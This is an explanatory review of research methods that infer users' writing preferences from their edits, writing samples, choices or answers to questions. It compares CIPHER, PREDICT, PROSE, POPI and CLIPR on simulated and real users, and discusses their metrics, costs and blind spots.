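Gao and colleagues built two writing tasks, summarizing documents and composing emails from notes. The documents come from public datasets of several types, and the simulated user has different preferences for each type.

| Material | What the simulated user wants |
|---|---|
| **Summaries** | |
| News article | a playful, positive, interactive story for young children, in short sentences |
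| Post from the forum site Reddit | a brief, emotional, immersive narrative in the second person that invites reflection |
| Wikipedia page | brief bullet points with parallel structure |
| Abstract of a research paper | an inquisitive tweet in simple English, with emojis and skillful foreshadowing |
| Film review | direct, concise questions and answers |
| **Emails** | |
| Notes on a personal problem | short, informal, conversational, no closing |
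| Review of a paper | casual, positive, clear, with a call to action |
| Tweet about a paper | engaging, personalized, professional, with a thankful closing |
| Summary of a paper | structured, respectful, to the point, with a professional greeting and closing |

The researchers gave each combination a purpose, such as explaining political news to children or reporting a milestone to a superior. Each run lasts 200 rounds and presents documents from all sources in mixed order, with 40 per source for summaries and 50 per source for emails. The assistant sees each document but isn't told its source.

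GPT-4 plays the user in two steps. It first reads the draft and answers yes or no to whether the text is good for someone who loves the style in question. If yes, the draft stands and the round counts as zero edits. If no, a second prompt has it revise the draft to fit the style. The researchers added the first step because GPT-4 always changed something when told to edit straight away, even in drafts that already fit.

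The edits can be drastic. In one example, the assistant wrote a sober paragraph about the arrest of a suspect in a $2 million jewelry robbery. The simulated user, who wants news written for small children, rewrote it as a story that opens "Once upon a time in the big, bustling city of New York". Hardly any of the draft survives, so the edit cost is high.

The researchers compared CIPHER with several other systems, all of which also used GPT-4. One does no learning. Another drafts for five rounds without learning, then infers one rule from those five edits and applies it to the remaining 195 documents. A third also uses a single rule for all documents, but infers it again in every round from all the edits so far. An in-context learning system puts the five past edits from the nearest contexts into the prompt. An oracle system is given the user's true preference.

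Besides the edit cost, they counted the tokens that went into and came out of the language model, since providers charge by the token. For systems that write descriptions, they also measured accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\Big\{ d_t = \arg\max_{d}\ \text{BERTScore}\big(f_t, F(d)\big) \Big\}$$

Here $d_t$ is the source of the document in round $t$, $F(d)$ is the true preference for source $d$, and BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning. A description counts as correct if it is closer to the true preference for the document's source than to the preference for any other source. A random guess would be right 20% of the time for summaries and 25% for emails.

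### What each system cost

These are averages over three runs. The CIPHER row is for the version that did best on summaries, with five retrieved descriptions and MPNET vectors.

| System | Summaries: edit cost | Accuracy | Tokens | Emails: edit cost | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | – | 150,000 | 31,103 | – | 165,000 |
| One early rule | 65,218 | 22% | 199,000 | 24,562 | 26% | 173,000 |
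| One rule, inferred afresh each round | 57,915 | 23% | 889,000 | 26,852 | 24% | 863,000 |
| In-context examples | 38,560 | – | 800,000 | 32,405 | – | 1,212,000 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 48% | 300,000 | 10,058 | 47% | 209,000 |
| Oracle | 6,573 | 100% | 167,000 | 1,851 | 100% | 162,000 |

Without learning, the average summary needed 241 tokens of editing. CIPHER reduced this to 165 and the oracle to 33, which means CIPHER closed a little over a third of the gap between no learning and the oracle. On emails it closed about 72% of the gap, and a version with BERT vectors did better, with a total of 8,391 tokens of editing over the 200 rounds. The share of drafts that the user left untouched rose only slightly over those rounds, so much of the saving came from smaller edits to drafts the user still changed.

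Gao and colleagues describe CIPHER's overhead as small. That's fair for emails, where it used about a quarter more tokens than the system that learned nothing, but less so for summaries, where it used twice as many. On both tasks, it used far fewer tokens than in-context learning, which relies on long prompts.

The comparison with in-context learning matters most for deciding whether to write rules down at all. CIPHER's edit cost was 14% lower on summaries and less than a third as high on emails, where the past examples didn't help at all. But the baseline could have been stronger. Its examples showed how the user had changed earlier drafts, but not the documents those drafts were about. The email prompt printed in the paper also labels the examples as summaries of articles. If the researchers ran this prompt, the wrong label probably hurt the baseline.

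Another system's results cast some doubt on the idea that CIPHER leads because it puts preferences into words. Like the in-context system, this one retrieved five past edits, but it had GPT-4 write down the preference it inferred from them before drafting. On summaries its cost was 40,747, slightly worse than with the plain examples. On emails its cost was 24,292, which was better than with the plain examples but still more than twice CIPHER's. Gao and colleagues attribute CIPHER's lead to leaving the long edits out of the prompt. Inferring each rule from a single edit may also be easier than finding one in five edits at once. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

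### One rule for everything

The researchers suggest that a single rule may have done worse on summaries than no learning because it pushes the model much further towards one style than the model would go by itself, so a wrong rule leaves more to correct. If the user wants questions and answers, a plain paragraph about a film is in the wrong format but has the right facts in roughly the right words, while a bedtime story based on the same review has to be completely rewritten.

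The oracle saved about 41,700 tokens of editing over the 200 summaries. If the savings were the same for each source, a perfect rule for one source would save about 8,300 tokens on its 40 documents. Those savings would be cancelled if the rule added just 52 tokens of editing to each of the other 160 documents. A single rule inferred from five mixed edits is also unlikely to be perfect for any source.

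The figure of 65,218 is shaky, however, because its standard deviation over the three runs was 17,466, about as large as the gap to no learning. One would expect such variation if the result depends on which documents turn up in the first five rounds. The rule that the system inferred afresh each round is better evidence. Its figure was 57,915 with a standard deviation of only 2,210, so it was reliably worse than no learning, even though the system had up to 199 edits to learn from. More edits don't help when no short phrase suits all five kinds of document.

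On emails, applying the early rule to everything cut the edit cost by about a fifth. The four email preferences are more alike than the summary preferences, which include a fairy tale and a list of bullet points, so a phrase about tone or length can suit several kinds of email. Whether a global rule is harmful thus depends on how much the user's wishes vary between contexts, and the researchers made the summary user vary about as much as possible. The sitcom characters of Li and colleagues wanted the same thing at work and at home in about two thirds of cases. For a real person, some rules probably should apply everywhere, but it is hard to know which.

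### Descriptions that are half right

CIPHER's descriptions matched the right source in about half of the rounds, well above the 20% expected from guessing. In the other rounds, the description looked more like what the user wanted for another kind of document.

Retrieval errors explain only part of this. On summaries, with MPNET vectors and one retrieved entry, the nearest stored context came from the right source in 82% of rounds, but the description was right in only 52%. So in at least 30% of rounds, CIPHER found the right kind of document but produced a description that fit another kind better. Gao and colleagues also checked the failures by hand and found that the most common problem was the explanation of the edit. The model often captured only some of what the user wanted. It tended to miss "brief" and "short sentences", frequently missed that a narrative was in the second person,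 and struggled with qualities such as "immersive" or "skillful foreshadowing". Merging the retrieved entries lost more detail. When some mentioned a second-person narrative and others just a narrative, the merged phrase often kept only the general word.

The simulated user is partly responsible for the missing "brief". Its preferences for Reddit posts include brevity, but in the researchers' example, the assistant's draft about a neighbor's cat is about 125 words long, and the edited version reaches about 115 words before the researchers cut it off for lack of space. This edit doesn't show that the user likes short texts.

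The stored phrases also show how a mistake can persist. For abstracts of research papers, the user wants a tweet with emojis. By round 20, CIPHER's description called for emojis and bullet points, which the user wants for Wikipedia pages. The bullet points were still there in rounds 111 and 193, when the wording was almost identical. The threshold seems to be the cause, because if GPT-4 accepts a bulleted draft with emojis, CIPHER stores the whole description again, including the bullets. CIPHER did better on film reviews. By round 123 its description asked for questions and answers, and by round 199 it also included "Whimsical Clarity".

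More accurate descriptions did not reliably lead to less editing. Among the four versions of CIPHER, the most accurate on summaries (57%) had the highest edit cost there, and the least accurate on emails (36%) had the lowest edit cost there. Each version was run three times, so some of this may be noise.

When CIPHER wrote emails, only about 26% of the entries it retrieved came from the right source, and picking entries at random would give 25%. Yet it reduced the editing that the emails needed by two thirds or more, so its success can't be due to recognizing which kind of email it was writing. It is also unclear how the descriptions could then be right 47% of the time, and Gao and colleagues don't explain it. More likely, a few phrases that suited most of the emails spread through the store, because the threshold keeps whatever has worked. That is closer to a good global rule than to a set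 of rules for different contexts. The summaries are therefore the better test of context-dependent learning, and the gain there was smaller.

### What the simulated user can't reveal

The simulated user is a model that edits drafts according to short phrases describing its preferences, so the experiments test whether a system can recover such phrases from edits. They can't test the researchers' starting conjecture that people's edits follow from preferences this simple, because the simulated user was built to satisfy it. GPT-4 wrote the drafts, explained the edits and played the user. It presumably uses "whimsical" in the same sense in all three roles, but a person reading the same rule might understand the word differently. Gao and colleagues ran small tests with people on the summaries, and these also favored CIPHER over in-context examples.

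The most detailed criticism came from a group at Apple. In *PREDICT*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024) objected to PRELUDE's measure of success, editing step and choice of preferences. They extended the analysis in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), where they gave assistants every possible subset of each true preference, had them write, and checked whether those with more accurate descriptions needed less editing. The correlation between accuracy and edit distance was −0.43 over both tasks and −0.26 on emails, where −1 would be a perfect relationship.

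Edit distance itself is part of the problem. In one test, a model summarized an encyclopedia article on hot dogs three times, twice as a haiku and once as a single short sentence. The two haikus were 17 edits apart, and one of them was 16 edits from the sentence. By this measure, a haiku can be closer to a plain sentence than to another haiku written from the same article and instruction. The problem is smaller when the user edits a draft rather than writing from scratch, because she keeps some of its words.

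But the simulated user may keep too much of the draft. In another of their examples, an assistant wrongly assumes that the user likes a question-and-answer format and writes about hot dogs that way. The simulated user, who wants a text for young children, simplifies the words and adds some "yummy" toppings but leaves the questions in place. Given the article and no draft, the same simulated user wrote two cheerful paragraphs without any questions. A system that learns from the edited version has no reason to correct its mistake, because the mistake is still in the user's text. The bullet points in the paper abstracts may have survived in the same way.

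The yes-or-no check adds to the problem, since a draft that meets 65% of the user's wishes can have zero edit cost, the same as one that meets all of them. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also point out that the hidden preferences overlap (four of the five summary preferences include some word for brevity) and that some, such as "clear", describe what a language model does anyway. This affects the email task most, leaving little to learn. A model judged how well each text showed the true preferences on a scale from −2 to 2. Emails from a system that had learned nothing scored 0.86, and the oracle's scored 1.57.

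### The same tasks with later models

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also ran both tasks again, in a study that used GPT-4o as the user and four models from 2024 as assistants. This time every system knew which source a document came from, so it didn't have to work out the context. These are the average edit distances:

| System | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 107.8 | 48.1 |
| In-context examples | 104.2 | 53.4 |
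| CIPHER, one retrieved description | 48.0 | 12.1 |
| CIPHER, five retrieved descriptions | 33.9 | 13.3 |

The order matches the one Gao and colleagues found. CIPHER with five descriptions cut the editing of summaries by 69%, against 32% in the original. The uncertainty is large, with a standard error of 19.9 on the 33.9. On emails it cut the editing by 72%, close to the original result. This fits the suspicion that context mattered for summaries and hardly at all for emails. But the runs also differed in their models and other details, so we can't attribute the whole improvement on summaries to knowing the source. Even with the context supplied, CIPHER fell well short of the oracle, whose distance for summaries was about 1.

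The accuracy measure was unreliable on the emails. CIPHER with one retrieved description scored 3%, while a system whose description was always blank scored 25%. A blank description is always closest to the same source, which is the correct one for a quarter of the emails.

In-context learning looks much better on PLUME, a revised benchmark by Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues in which the user writes her own version of each text without seeing a draft. The preferences are stranger and harder to satisfy by accident, such as using ampersands for "and" or writing in the style of old-time radio. On the scale from −2 to 2, averaged over both tasks and four models, texts from a system with no learning scored −1.00, CIPHER with five descriptions 0.09, in-context examples 1.37 and the oracle 1.83. The earlier test in *PREDICT* ranked the systems in the same order.

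Two changes favor the examples here. Each example is now a complete piece of the user's own writing, together with the article or notes behind it, whereas PRELUDE's baseline had only drafts and corrections. The preferences also now include forms such as a tweet or a screenplay, which are easy to copy but hard to describe in a phrase. So CIPHER's advantage over in-context learning holds for a user who corrects drafts but may not hold for one who supplies writing samples. But *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) warns that making people write summaries from scratch so that a system can learn from them would probably worsen their experience. The original tasks also remain in use. For instance, *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* adapts both to compare ways of training a model on edits.

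GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now several generations old, but the revised benchmark gives some reason to doubt that a stronger model would be enough for CIPHER to explain edits well. With one retrieved description, CIPHER's score on summaries was −0.33 with Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest of the four assistants, and 0.24 with GPT-4o-mini, but it fell to −0.14 with GPT-4o, the strongest. GPT-4o's descriptions were only about 60 to 70 characters long, while the true preferences were about 120. CIPHER's prompts ask for a short phrase with widely used preferences, and a model that follows instructions well will write just that. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues ran what they regard as the same procedure with differently worded prompts, and it did clearly better with the same models. Their own method, PROSE, improved on CIPHER further by checking each description against the user's writing before keeping it.

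## Methods for inferring more precise rules

Language models that infer a user's preferences often produce rules that would suit almost anyone. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes the description that a small, untrained model wrote for a simulated college student after seeing four of the student's choices between pairs of explanations. The description listed clear and concise explanations, detailed information and good organization. The first two preferences conflict, and nothing in the list distinguishes this student from other readers. The same model inferred that a simulated child in elementary school preferred formal, structured language.

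A rule such as "be clear and concise" changes little, because assistants already write that way. CIPHER's prompts encourage such rules, and the method stores each one without checking it. Some later methods check a candidate rule by having the assistant write with it and a model compare the result with the user's own text. Others train a model to write descriptions that help predict the user's choices, or ask the user.

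### Trying a rule out

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues at Apple started with a method called PREDICT in 2024. For each text that the user has written, the assistant attempts the same task with the rules inferred so far. A model compares the two texts and revises the rules, up to three times. PREDICT then splits compound rules into components so that it can discard a wrong component and keep the rest. For example, "write as if the events could happen with emojis interspersed" becomes "write using conditional expressions" and "use emojis". Finally, it tests each component against several of the user's texts and drops any component with weak support.

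Researchers tested PREDICT on writing tasks and in a small grid world, where simulated users collect objects whose shape or color they like. Each true preference in the grid world is a short statement about one shape or color, so the researchers could count how many a system recovered. The overlap between PREDICT's list and the true one (shared rules divided by all rules in either list) was 0.49, against 0.41 for a version that inferred once and verified nothing. The extra steps brought a modest gain, even though each simulated user had only four preferences. On the writing tasks, splitting rules into components made no clear difference to the average quality of the texts, though the results varied less between runs.

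PROSE, which the same group presented in 2025, allows more rounds of revision. Like PREDICT, it learns from finished texts instead of edits, so the assistant's draft can't influence what the user writes, and the system can learn from all her texts. But PROSE also needs the material behind each text, such as the notes or requests that prompted an old email, because the assistant has to attempt the same task. The user never sees that attempt, so the system can't tell which differences from her text would have bothered her.

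When the user supplies a new text, PROSE proceeds as follows:

1. It retrieves up to three earlier texts from similar tasks, together with the rules it inferred from them, and has a model merge those rules into one description.
2. The assistant does the new task with this description, without seeing the user's version.
3. A model compares the two versions and revises the description to reduce the difference.
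4. The assistant writes again with the revised description. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the texts match, the description stops changing, or five rounds have passed.

The prompt for revising the description differs sharply from CIPHER's. It tells the model to look for everything from "distinct quirks to broader stylistic tendencies", to make as few changes as possible, and not to soften the existing rules.

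One example in the paper shows how the description changed over successive rounds. The simulated user wanted a question-and-answer structure, personification, archaic language and the style of a podcast. After one round, the description specified a poetic narrative with archaic language and vivid imagery. The second round added a podcast or broadcast format, but also "slightly modern" archaic language, a contradiction that the third round removed. By the fifth, the description required episode titles that evoke transformation and mystery, and an ending with harmony and enlightenment.

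The podcast format was a real discovery that a single inference had missed, but the titles and the ending probably came from the one text the model was comparing. The process stops when the texts match, which rarely happens because two writers almost never produce identical texts. The model can therefore keep finding differences after it has found the important ones, and each additional rule makes the description more specific to one document.

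### Checking each rule against other texts

Consistency verification is meant to remove such rules. PROSE collects the descriptions from all rounds, splits them into components and has a model judge each component against each relevant earlier text. The verdicts run from "strongly confirms" (2) through "neutral" (0) to "strongly contradicts" (−2). For a component $p$ and earlier texts $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the score is the average

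$$v(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(p, w_i), \qquad s(p, w_i) \in \{-2,-1,0,1,2\},$$

and PROSE drops the component if $v(p)$ is below a threshold.

Suppose the user with the bullet points has just written notes on a glacier, refinement has produced four candidate rules, and the system has three earlier sets of notes to check them against. The numbers are invented, except the threshold of 0.5, which the researchers chose for GPT-4o.

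| Candidate rule | Lake | River | Mountain | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use bullet points | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | keep |
| Write numbers as digits | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | keep |
| Start with the location | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.33 | drop |
| Mention the color of the ice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | drop |

The rule about ice fits only the text on the glacier, and verification is meant to remove such rules. The rule about digits is harder to judge because only the notes on the lake contained any numbers. The other two texts count as neutral and lower the rule's average score. The researchers tuned the threshold for each model. At 0.75, the value they used for one of the other models, PROSE would delete this rule although the user has never broken it. At 0.25, their lowest setting, it would keep the rule about location, which she follows only some of the time. Averaging can give similar scores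 to a habit that rarely has a chance to appear and a habit that the user doesn't have.

In the researchers' logs, verification removed rules such as "be concise and direct", which was unrelated to the true preferences, and "include personal details about characters", which fit only one text. It also removed "use rhetorical questions sparingly" for a user who liked rhetorical questions, because she used them more than sparingly. Only the word "sparingly" was wrong, but splitting the rule into components hadn't separated that word from the rest.

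### How much the extra steps gained

The researchers tested PROSE on PLUME, their revision of Gao and colleagues' tasks. GPT-4o played nine users, five for summaries and four for emails, and wrote five texts as each user. The researchers tested four models as the assistant, repeating each run with five random seeds. GPT-4o also judged how well each assistant text reflected the user's true preferences, on the scale from −2 to 2.

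The reported 33% gain over CIPHER is 33 percentage points on a scale where 0% is the score of an assistant that has learned nothing and 100% is the oracle's score.

| System | Average score | Position between no learning and the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | −1.00 | 0% |
| CIPHER, one retrieved description | 0.14 | 40% |
| One inference per text, with PROSE's prompts | 0.74 | 61% |
| PROSE | 1.07 | 73% |
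| In-context examples | 1.37 | 84% |
| PROSE with in-context examples | 1.49 | 88% |
| Oracle | 1.83 | 100% |

The third row is conceptually the same method as CIPHER with different prompts, and it accounts for about 21 of the 33 points. Refinement and verification together add the other 12. Most of the improvement therefore came from better prompts, which add no running cost. Verification by itself added less than 2 points and mainly shortens the description. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues explain that the rules it removes rarely do harm, because the assistant either does what they require anyway or ignores them as irrelevant.

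PROSE's rules were also hardly closer to the true ones than CIPHER's. When GPT-4o rated how well the rules matched on a scale from 0 to 4, PROSE averaged 1.49 and CIPHER about 1.45, and CIPHER did better on emails. PROSE's descriptions averaged about 450 to 880 characters, depending on the model and the task, several times the length of the true preferences. This is partly because the models had trouble naming an overall form. For a user who wanted "the style of a tweet", PROSE collected rules about emojis, hashtags and brevity without ever mentioning tweets. An assistant that follows all of these rules writes something like a tweet, so the text scores well, but a user reading the list would have to work out that the rules describe a tweet.

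The wording and order of such a list also matter. When the researchers sorted the components by length instead of keeping the model's order, performance fell by an average of 11%. If an assistant is this sensitive to order, a user could change its output just by rearranging her rules, even if her preferences stay the same.

In-context examples did better than PROSE on average, but with GPT-4o as the assistant the two scored nearly the same, at 1.35 for PROSE and 1.32 for the examples. The examples were better for strong preferences about form, such as writing a screenplay, and PROSE was better for tone, such as being sharply critical. Combining the two scored about 4 points higher than the examples alone on average, and 9 points higher with GPT-4o, where the gain was largest. However, the combination loses PROSE's advantage of a shorter prompt, because it includes the examples, which take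 about ten times as many tokens as PROSE's descriptions.

When the researchers reran Gao and colleagues' editing tasks, PROSE reduced the average edit distance for summaries to 9.3, about a quarter of CIPHER's. For emails, PROSE's average was 14.1, slightly worse than CIPHER's best result. All these figures have large uncertainty.

PROSE used about six times as many tokens to learn preferences as the version that inferred them once with the same prompts. The earlier paper on PREDICT gives the same ratios, 5.87 for tokens read and 6.07 for tokens written, although PREDICT stopped after three rounds and PROSE could run for five. The PROSE figures may have been copied from that paper, in which case PROSE probably used more tokens than reported.

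In all these comparisons, a simulated user wrote the texts and a model judged them. The researchers also asked 16 people to compare texts in pairs, covering four of the nine sets of preferences. These people preferred texts from PROSE with examples to texts from examples alone 69% of the time, and to CIPHER's texts 92% of the time. This gives the model's judgments some support. But the preferences still belonged to simulated users, and the people never compared texts from PROSE without examples, so the test doesn't show how well the written rules work by themselves.

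### Training a model to write descriptions

PROSE uses a general model to infer preferences and then corrects its inferences. POPI, a method by Chen and colleagues, instead trains a model to infer them. The model writes one description per user, called a preference summary, which is used for all of that user's requests. Its input is a small set of signals about the user, usually a few pairs of responses marked with which one the user preferred.

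The training signal comes from another pair of responses to some request $x$. The user preferred $y^{+}$ to $y^{-}$. A second model, the generator, stays fixed and computes how likely each response is, once with the description $z$ in its prompt and once without it. If $\pi$ stands for those probabilities, the benefit of the description is

$$m(z) = \log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x,z)}{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x,z)}{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)},$$

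and the reward is $\log \sigma(\beta\, m(z))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. This is the loss from direct preference optimization with its sign reversed and the description added to the prompt.

To illustrate with invented numbers how this works against generic descriptions, suppose that the user is a child who chose a simple explanation over a technical one, and that $\beta$ is 0.05. The description "explain things as you would to a child" raises the log-probability of the simple explanation by 12 and lowers that of the technical one by 8. The benefit is 20, and the reward is $\log\sigma(0.05 \times 20) = -0.31$. The description "clear and concise" raises both by 3, so its benefit is 0 and the reward is $\log\sigma(0) = -0.69$, the same as for an empty description. The same is true of any description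 that fits both responses equally well, even if it sounds reasonable.

The model can't learn from this reward by ordinary training, because the description is a sequence of words it has sampled. The researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. The model writes eight descriptions for each user, and training makes it more likely to write ones like those that did better than the rest. A further penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the way it originally wrote, so the descriptions stay readable.

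Chen and colleagues also show that the average loss over all users has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big(P \,\|\, P_{\pi}\big) + H(y^{+}\succ y^{-}\mid x) - I(y^{+}\succ y^{-};\, z \mid x).$$

The first term is the generator's error in predicting the choice from the request and the description. The second is how uncertain the choice is given only the request, which training can't change. The third is the information that the description adds about the choice, which is zero if the description only repeats what the request already makes obvious. Because the loss also includes the generator's error, training may favor descriptions that happen to suit this generator, so the researchers had to test separately whether other models could use them.

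The researchers used four sets of tasks. *Review* covers whether a user prefers positive or negative reviews of media, and short or long ones. *ELIX* covers explanations of scientific topics at five levels, from child to expert. *Roleplay* is open-ended dialogue with detailed synthetic characters, and *AlignX* draws on forum discussions. For each of the first three, the researchers trained on 20,000 samples, each from a different user with four labeled choices (eight in *Roleplay*). Small models, with about 3 billion parameters, wrote the descriptions and the responses.

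For the first three tasks, GPT-4o read the user's true profile and chose between a personalized response and one the same generator wrote without any information about the user. A method that does nothing useful would therefore win about 50% of the time.

| What the generator received | Explanations | Reviews | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's labeled choices | 49% | 53% | 35% |
| Description from the untrained model | 47% | 58% | 39% |
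| Description from POPI | 64% | 81% | 55% |

On the explanation task, training shortened the descriptions from about 540 tokens to about 50. Telling the untrained model to write short descriptions left its win rate at 48%, so the improvement didn't come from brevity. POPI also did better on a measure that doesn't involve a judge, the share of cases in which personalization shifted the generator toward the user's preferred response. Its advantage on this measure was small in *Roleplay*, at 55% against 53%.

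The trained descriptions are only somewhat specific. They called for technical accuracy and jargon for the expert, and "child-centric language and simple definitions" for the child. The description for a preteen contained the same phrase, so the model hadn't distinguished the preteen from the child. The explanation task has only five kinds of user, so a model that has seen 20,000 users may mostly be learning to recognize which kind each one is. The benchmark doesn't test whether the model could describe a habit that hardly anyone in the training data shares, and personalization is most useful for such habits.

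*AlignX* gives a reason to doubt it. The paper splits the test by the kind of information available about the user. With demographic details, POPI's descriptions shifted the generator in the right direction in 60% of cases. The figure was 50% with only the user's labeled choices and 51% with only the user's own posts, no better than chance. Demographic details describe a group the user belongs to, while choices and posts are closer to the behavior the other methods learn from.

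### Descriptions for models that had no part in the training

Chen and colleagues then gave POPI's descriptions to eight models not used in the training, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o-mini and two Mistral models. On reviews, the descriptions helped all eight, winning 80% of comparisons on average, against 63% for the user's labeled choices and 54% for the untrained model's descriptions. On explanations, they averaged 71%, against 63% for the labeled choices, although the choices worked better with DeepSeek-R1 and slightly better with Claude. POPI's small model also did better than an untrained model 30 times its size, whose descriptions averaged 64%.

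On *Roleplay*, POPI's win rate averaged 53%, but its descriptions made the responses worse for three of the eight models. Claude's responses won only 38% of the time with the descriptions and 14% with raw examples. According to the researchers, the eight choices cover many topics and contain little about the character features that the judge looks for. The researchers tested each model on only 160 or 200 comparisons and trained POPI only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

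A further experiment shows why the generator has to stay fixed while the other model learns to write descriptions. When the researchers trained the two models in alternation, using even smaller models, the descriptions grew to an average of 2,048 tokens, presumably the maximum length. The pair performed about as well as before, but the descriptions, though still text, had become useful only to the generator trained with them. When an untrained generator received them, its win rate dropped to 17%.

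### Asking the user

A system can also ask the user questions. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, which infers rules from a short conversation. It is meant for household robots and similar assistants that choose among a fixed set of actions rather than write text. For example, if someone asks for something to drink with a sandwich, iced tea, water and coffee all satisfy the request, and the assistant has to choose the one this person would want.

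CLIPR starts with about ten example requests and their possible actions, without the right answers. A language model looks for features on which the actions differ, such as temperature or sweetness, and asks the user about those that the conversation hasn't settled. When the model judges that it has enough information, or reaches its question limit, it writes a numbered list of rules. The examples are meant to keep the questions on matters that will affect the assistant's decisions.

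A model can get the scope of a rule wrong even when the user answers its question directly. In a published excerpt from the researchers' user study, the model asked whether a participant wanted cold or hot drinks with a meal. The participant answered "Cold, always" and later added that they avoided caffeine after 2 pm. The resulting rules were to serve all drinks cold and to avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch. The first rule extends an answer about meals to every drink of the day, and the second replaces an exact time with a vague one.

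CLIPR can catch such mistakes later. The user accepts or corrects each decision, and the system tracks its accuracy. If accuracy in the latest batch falls far enough below the average so far, by default more than 1.5 standard deviations, a model checks whether the rules caused the drop and may ask the user another question. With an average of 80% and a standard deviation of 10 points, a batch below 65% would trigger this check. CLIPR adopts a revised list only if it does at least as well as the old one on decisions the user has already judged. Unlike PROSE's verification, which looks for signs of a rule in earlier texts, this test checks what the assistant would do with the rule.

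The researchers checked whether the test was useful by having a simulated user give contradictory answers. CLIPR rejected 12 of 14 proposed revisions on one dataset, 8 of 13 on another and 5 of 6 on the third. Accuracy was 2 to 11 percentage points higher with the test than without it.

### CLIPR's datasets and results on unfamiliar tasks

The three datasets are *AmbiK*, which contains instructions to a kitchen robot, *Housekeep*, in which an assistant decides where to put household objects, and *Mobile Manipulation*, in which a robot fetches items such as a soda. The original annotators disagreed with one another, so Hyk and Saisubramanian created one consistent simulated user for each dataset. The figures below are percentages of correct choices, averaged over four models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

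| System | AmbiK | Housekeep | Mobile Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 50 | 28 | 31 |
| Examples with the right answers | 83 | 38 | 27 |
| GATE | 64 | 34 | 60 |
| CIPHER, better of two versions | 73 | 44 | 58 |
| CLIPR | 83 | 48 | 67 |

GATE, an earlier method, also asks questions but gives the assistant the whole transcript instead of a list of rules. Hyk and Saisubramanian see CLIPR's lead over GATE as evidence for writing the rules down, but CLIPR also received corrections after its decisions, which weakens that evidence. CIPHER is at a disadvantage too, because it was designed to learn from long edits, and the difference between two short actions gives it little to learn from. On *Housekeep*, where the right place for an object depends on its category, even CLIPR was wrong more than half the time, perhaps because a short list of rules can't hold that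 many separate facts.

To test the methods on unfamiliar tasks, the researchers built a fourth set of 55 decisions. Of these, 14 resembled the examples that CLIPR had used for its questions. The other 41 changed the objects, the people present or the time of day, or were set outside the kitchen. With simulated users, CLIPR chose correctly in 98% of the unfamiliar cases, GATE in 96% and CIPHER in 93%.

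Thirty people aged 18 to 30 then used the same three systems. On familiar tasks, CLIPR reached 84%, GATE 70% and CIPHER 61%, and CLIPR's lead over both was statistically significant. On unfamiliar tasks, the figures were 87%, 85% and 81%, and only CLIPR's lead over CIPHER was significant. All three systems did better on the unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that those tasks were easier. The experiment shows that people's rules can carry over to new objects and situations, though a plain transcript carried over nearly as well. Both sets of tasks involved the same seven preferences, such as hot or cold drinks, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a new task raises a preference that the conversation never covered.

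Of the 30 participants, 29 agreed that CLIPR's rules described their preferences accurately. This is encouraging, but agreeing with reasonable rules is easier than noticing that some are missing.

### Inputs, costs and blind spots

| | PROSE | POPI | CLIPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the user provides** | Finished texts, with the material behind them (five per user in the tests) | Four to eight choices between responses, or other information about the user | Answers to about five to ten questions, then a verdict on each decision |
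| **Cost per user** | About six times the tokens of a single inference for each new text | One short description, after an expensive training run shared by all users | A short conversation, and the effort of judging decisions |
| **Rules it tends to miss** | Overall forms, such as a screenplay, and habits that rarely have a chance to appear | Habits that few training users share, and preferences that change with the context | Preferences that the example tasks don't raise, and large numbers of separate facts |
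| **Evidence from people** | 16 people compared texts from PROSE combined with examples | None | 30 people used it on kitchen decisions |

PREDICT needs the same input as PROSE and was tested without human participants. POPI was judged by a model in three tasks and by its agreement with existing labels in the fourth. CLIPR's results on its three main datasets all come from simulated users, but no model was needed as a judge because each decision had one right answer.

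PROSE requires the provider to run more model calls whenever the user writes something. Each round of refinement takes about three calls, so five rounds take about 15. Checking 12 components against three earlier texts takes another 36, while CIPHER needs at most three calls per document. With POPI, the provider does most of the computation in advance, and adding a user takes very little more. CLIPR used up to 96% fewer calls than CIPHER, but much of that reduction came from handling ten requests in each call. People usually make requests one at a time, so a deployed system would save fewer calls. It would also need users to keep correcting its choices, which shifts some of the work to them.

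None of these methods was tested on users whose wishes depend on the kind of document, the problem that made summaries difficult in Gao and colleagues' work. In its main tests, PROSE was always given the user and topic of each text. POPI writes a single description for all requests. Letting it write a new one for each request raised its win rate on explanations only from 64% to 66%, but this is weak evidence about users whose wishes vary, because each simulated reader in that task wants the same level of explanation for every topic. Hyk and Saisubramanian leave more complex conditional preferences to future work.

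## Tests with real people in place of simulated users

People who edit a draft get tired, overlook things and sometimes don't care much about the text. A model that plays the user has none of these limits, so results with simulated users don't show how much a system can learn from real people's edits. Gao and colleagues checked some of CIPHER's summaries with people, but those people did only part of the simulated user's job.

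### People applying an assigned preference

In the first check, seven evaluators from the researchers' personal network compared summaries in pairs. Each test used 15 pairs from the last 50 of the 200 rounds, three for each kind of document. A majority vote decided each pair. CIPHER won 11 of the 15 pairs (73.3%) against in-context examples. Coin flips would produce at least 11 wins about 6% of the time, so this is fairly weak evidence.

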